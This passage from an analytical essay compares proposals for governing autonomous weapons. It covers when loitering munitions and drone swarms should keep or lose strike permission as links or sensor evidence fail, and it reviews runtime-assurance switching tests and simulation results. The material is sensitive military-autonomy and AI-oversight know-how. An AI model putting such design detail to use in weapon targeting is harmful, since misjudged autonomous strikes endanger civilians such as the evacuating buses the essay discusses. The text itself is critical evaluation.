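Deveraux treats a poor communications link mostly as a reason to use autonomy. The monograph lists degraded communications and a lack of air support among the circumstances that might justify autonomous weapons. In one hypothetical mission, a soldier supervises a swarm of small drones that protects a unit from enemy aircraft. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander may let the soldier stop supervising and join the fight while the drones carry on. In another mission, loitering munitions watch an enemy supply route and attack groups of three or more vehicles, with or without a working link.

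Oktenli's munition loses permissions when its evidence fails, while Deveraux's can keep or even gain them when people can no longer supervise it. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Oktenli is concerned with losing any evidence that a strike requires, while Deveraux is mainly concerned with losing the link, which doesn't make a tank harder to recognise. Deveraux's limit on time without human contact is also a simple way to shrink permissions. It needs only a clock, and if that clock runs independently of position signals, an enemy can't postpone the limit by faking them.

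In the supply-route mission, three buses carrying people away from the fighting also count as a group of three vehicles. A planner can reduce the danger to them with better target criteria, but a rule fixed at launch doesn't change if smoke later makes buses and fuel lorries look alike. A commander could fill this gap by setting Deveraux's restrictions first and adding Oktenli's rules for withdrawing permission within them. Deveraux accepts that commanders need less certainty when the enemy is overwhelming a position, which is consistent with a threshold that depends on the harm of holding fire.

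Deveraux is wary of automatic retreat, and interprets the Pentagon's directive as requiring a weapon that can't obtain new guidance to destroy itself or return to base. That interpretation seems stricter than the text requires. Deveraux calls the requirement an extra burden on units with poor communications. The loss from holding fire depends on the weapon. Quoting Scharre, Deveraux explains that commanders were reluctant to launch expensive search weapons without a definite target, because a weapon that found nothing was wasted. Holding fire wastes less if the weapon can return and fly again.

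Accountability becomes harder when nobody sees the strike. Fernandez would have the software record every halt and every change between halting and executing, along with the evidence it had at the time. A munition destroys its records when it explodes, so investigators would need it to transmit them first, and enemy jamming might block the transmission.

### What engineers have tested

The best physical evidence comes from the delivery robot. Jäger and colleagues tested the 2026 version in two kinds of simulation and then on a real machine. The switching system kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when they used an uncertified controller trained by imitation. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle. The robot could also choose among several backup controllers to recover faster.

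These results show that software can quickly withdraw and restore a controller's permission on a real machine. They are weaker evidence that this would work under jamming. The robot's safe region is based on its distance from its path and the direction it faces, which are much easier to define than whether a shape is a launcher. Deliberately introduced faults are also a milder test than an opponent who has studied the switching rule.

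Oktenli has built software versions of parts of the scheme. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026) combines operator quality, confidence in the context, environmental threat and sensor trust into one number, then uses it to assign one of five levels of authority. It applies hysteresis to its environmental warnings. The recovery software has been tested in more than 27,000 simulated trials. Both are still simulations, and both list hardware tests as future work.

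Oktenli's research proposal to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, reports an unsafe-action rate of 3.4% over 350 simulated runs. The rate was 42.3% for a simple on-off threshold and 18.7% for Simplex, the kind of switching that Jäger and colleagues use. For its planned physical tests, the proposal defines an unsafe action as any command that exceeds the speed or turning rate allowed at the current level of authority. If the simulations used the same definition, the figures measure how well the software kept to its own limits, not whether it would have attacked the right target.

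The proposal is for 75 runs with a small rover that cost $484 in parts. It describes the rover as operational, but *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026) said in March that assembly was still in progress. Neither reports results from the physical rover. At the lowest level of authority, the rover's motors switch off, which is sensible for a ground vehicle but would make a flying munition crash.

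Combining everything into one number also fits poorly with the August essay. A munition with no link and a perfect camera might get the same score as one with a perfect link and a camera obscured by smoke, yet they should lose different permissions. The essay's list of evidence for each action avoids this problem, but Oktenli has published no test of that list on a weapon. Fernandez leaves trials in real systems to future work, and Deveraux's future missions are hypothetical.
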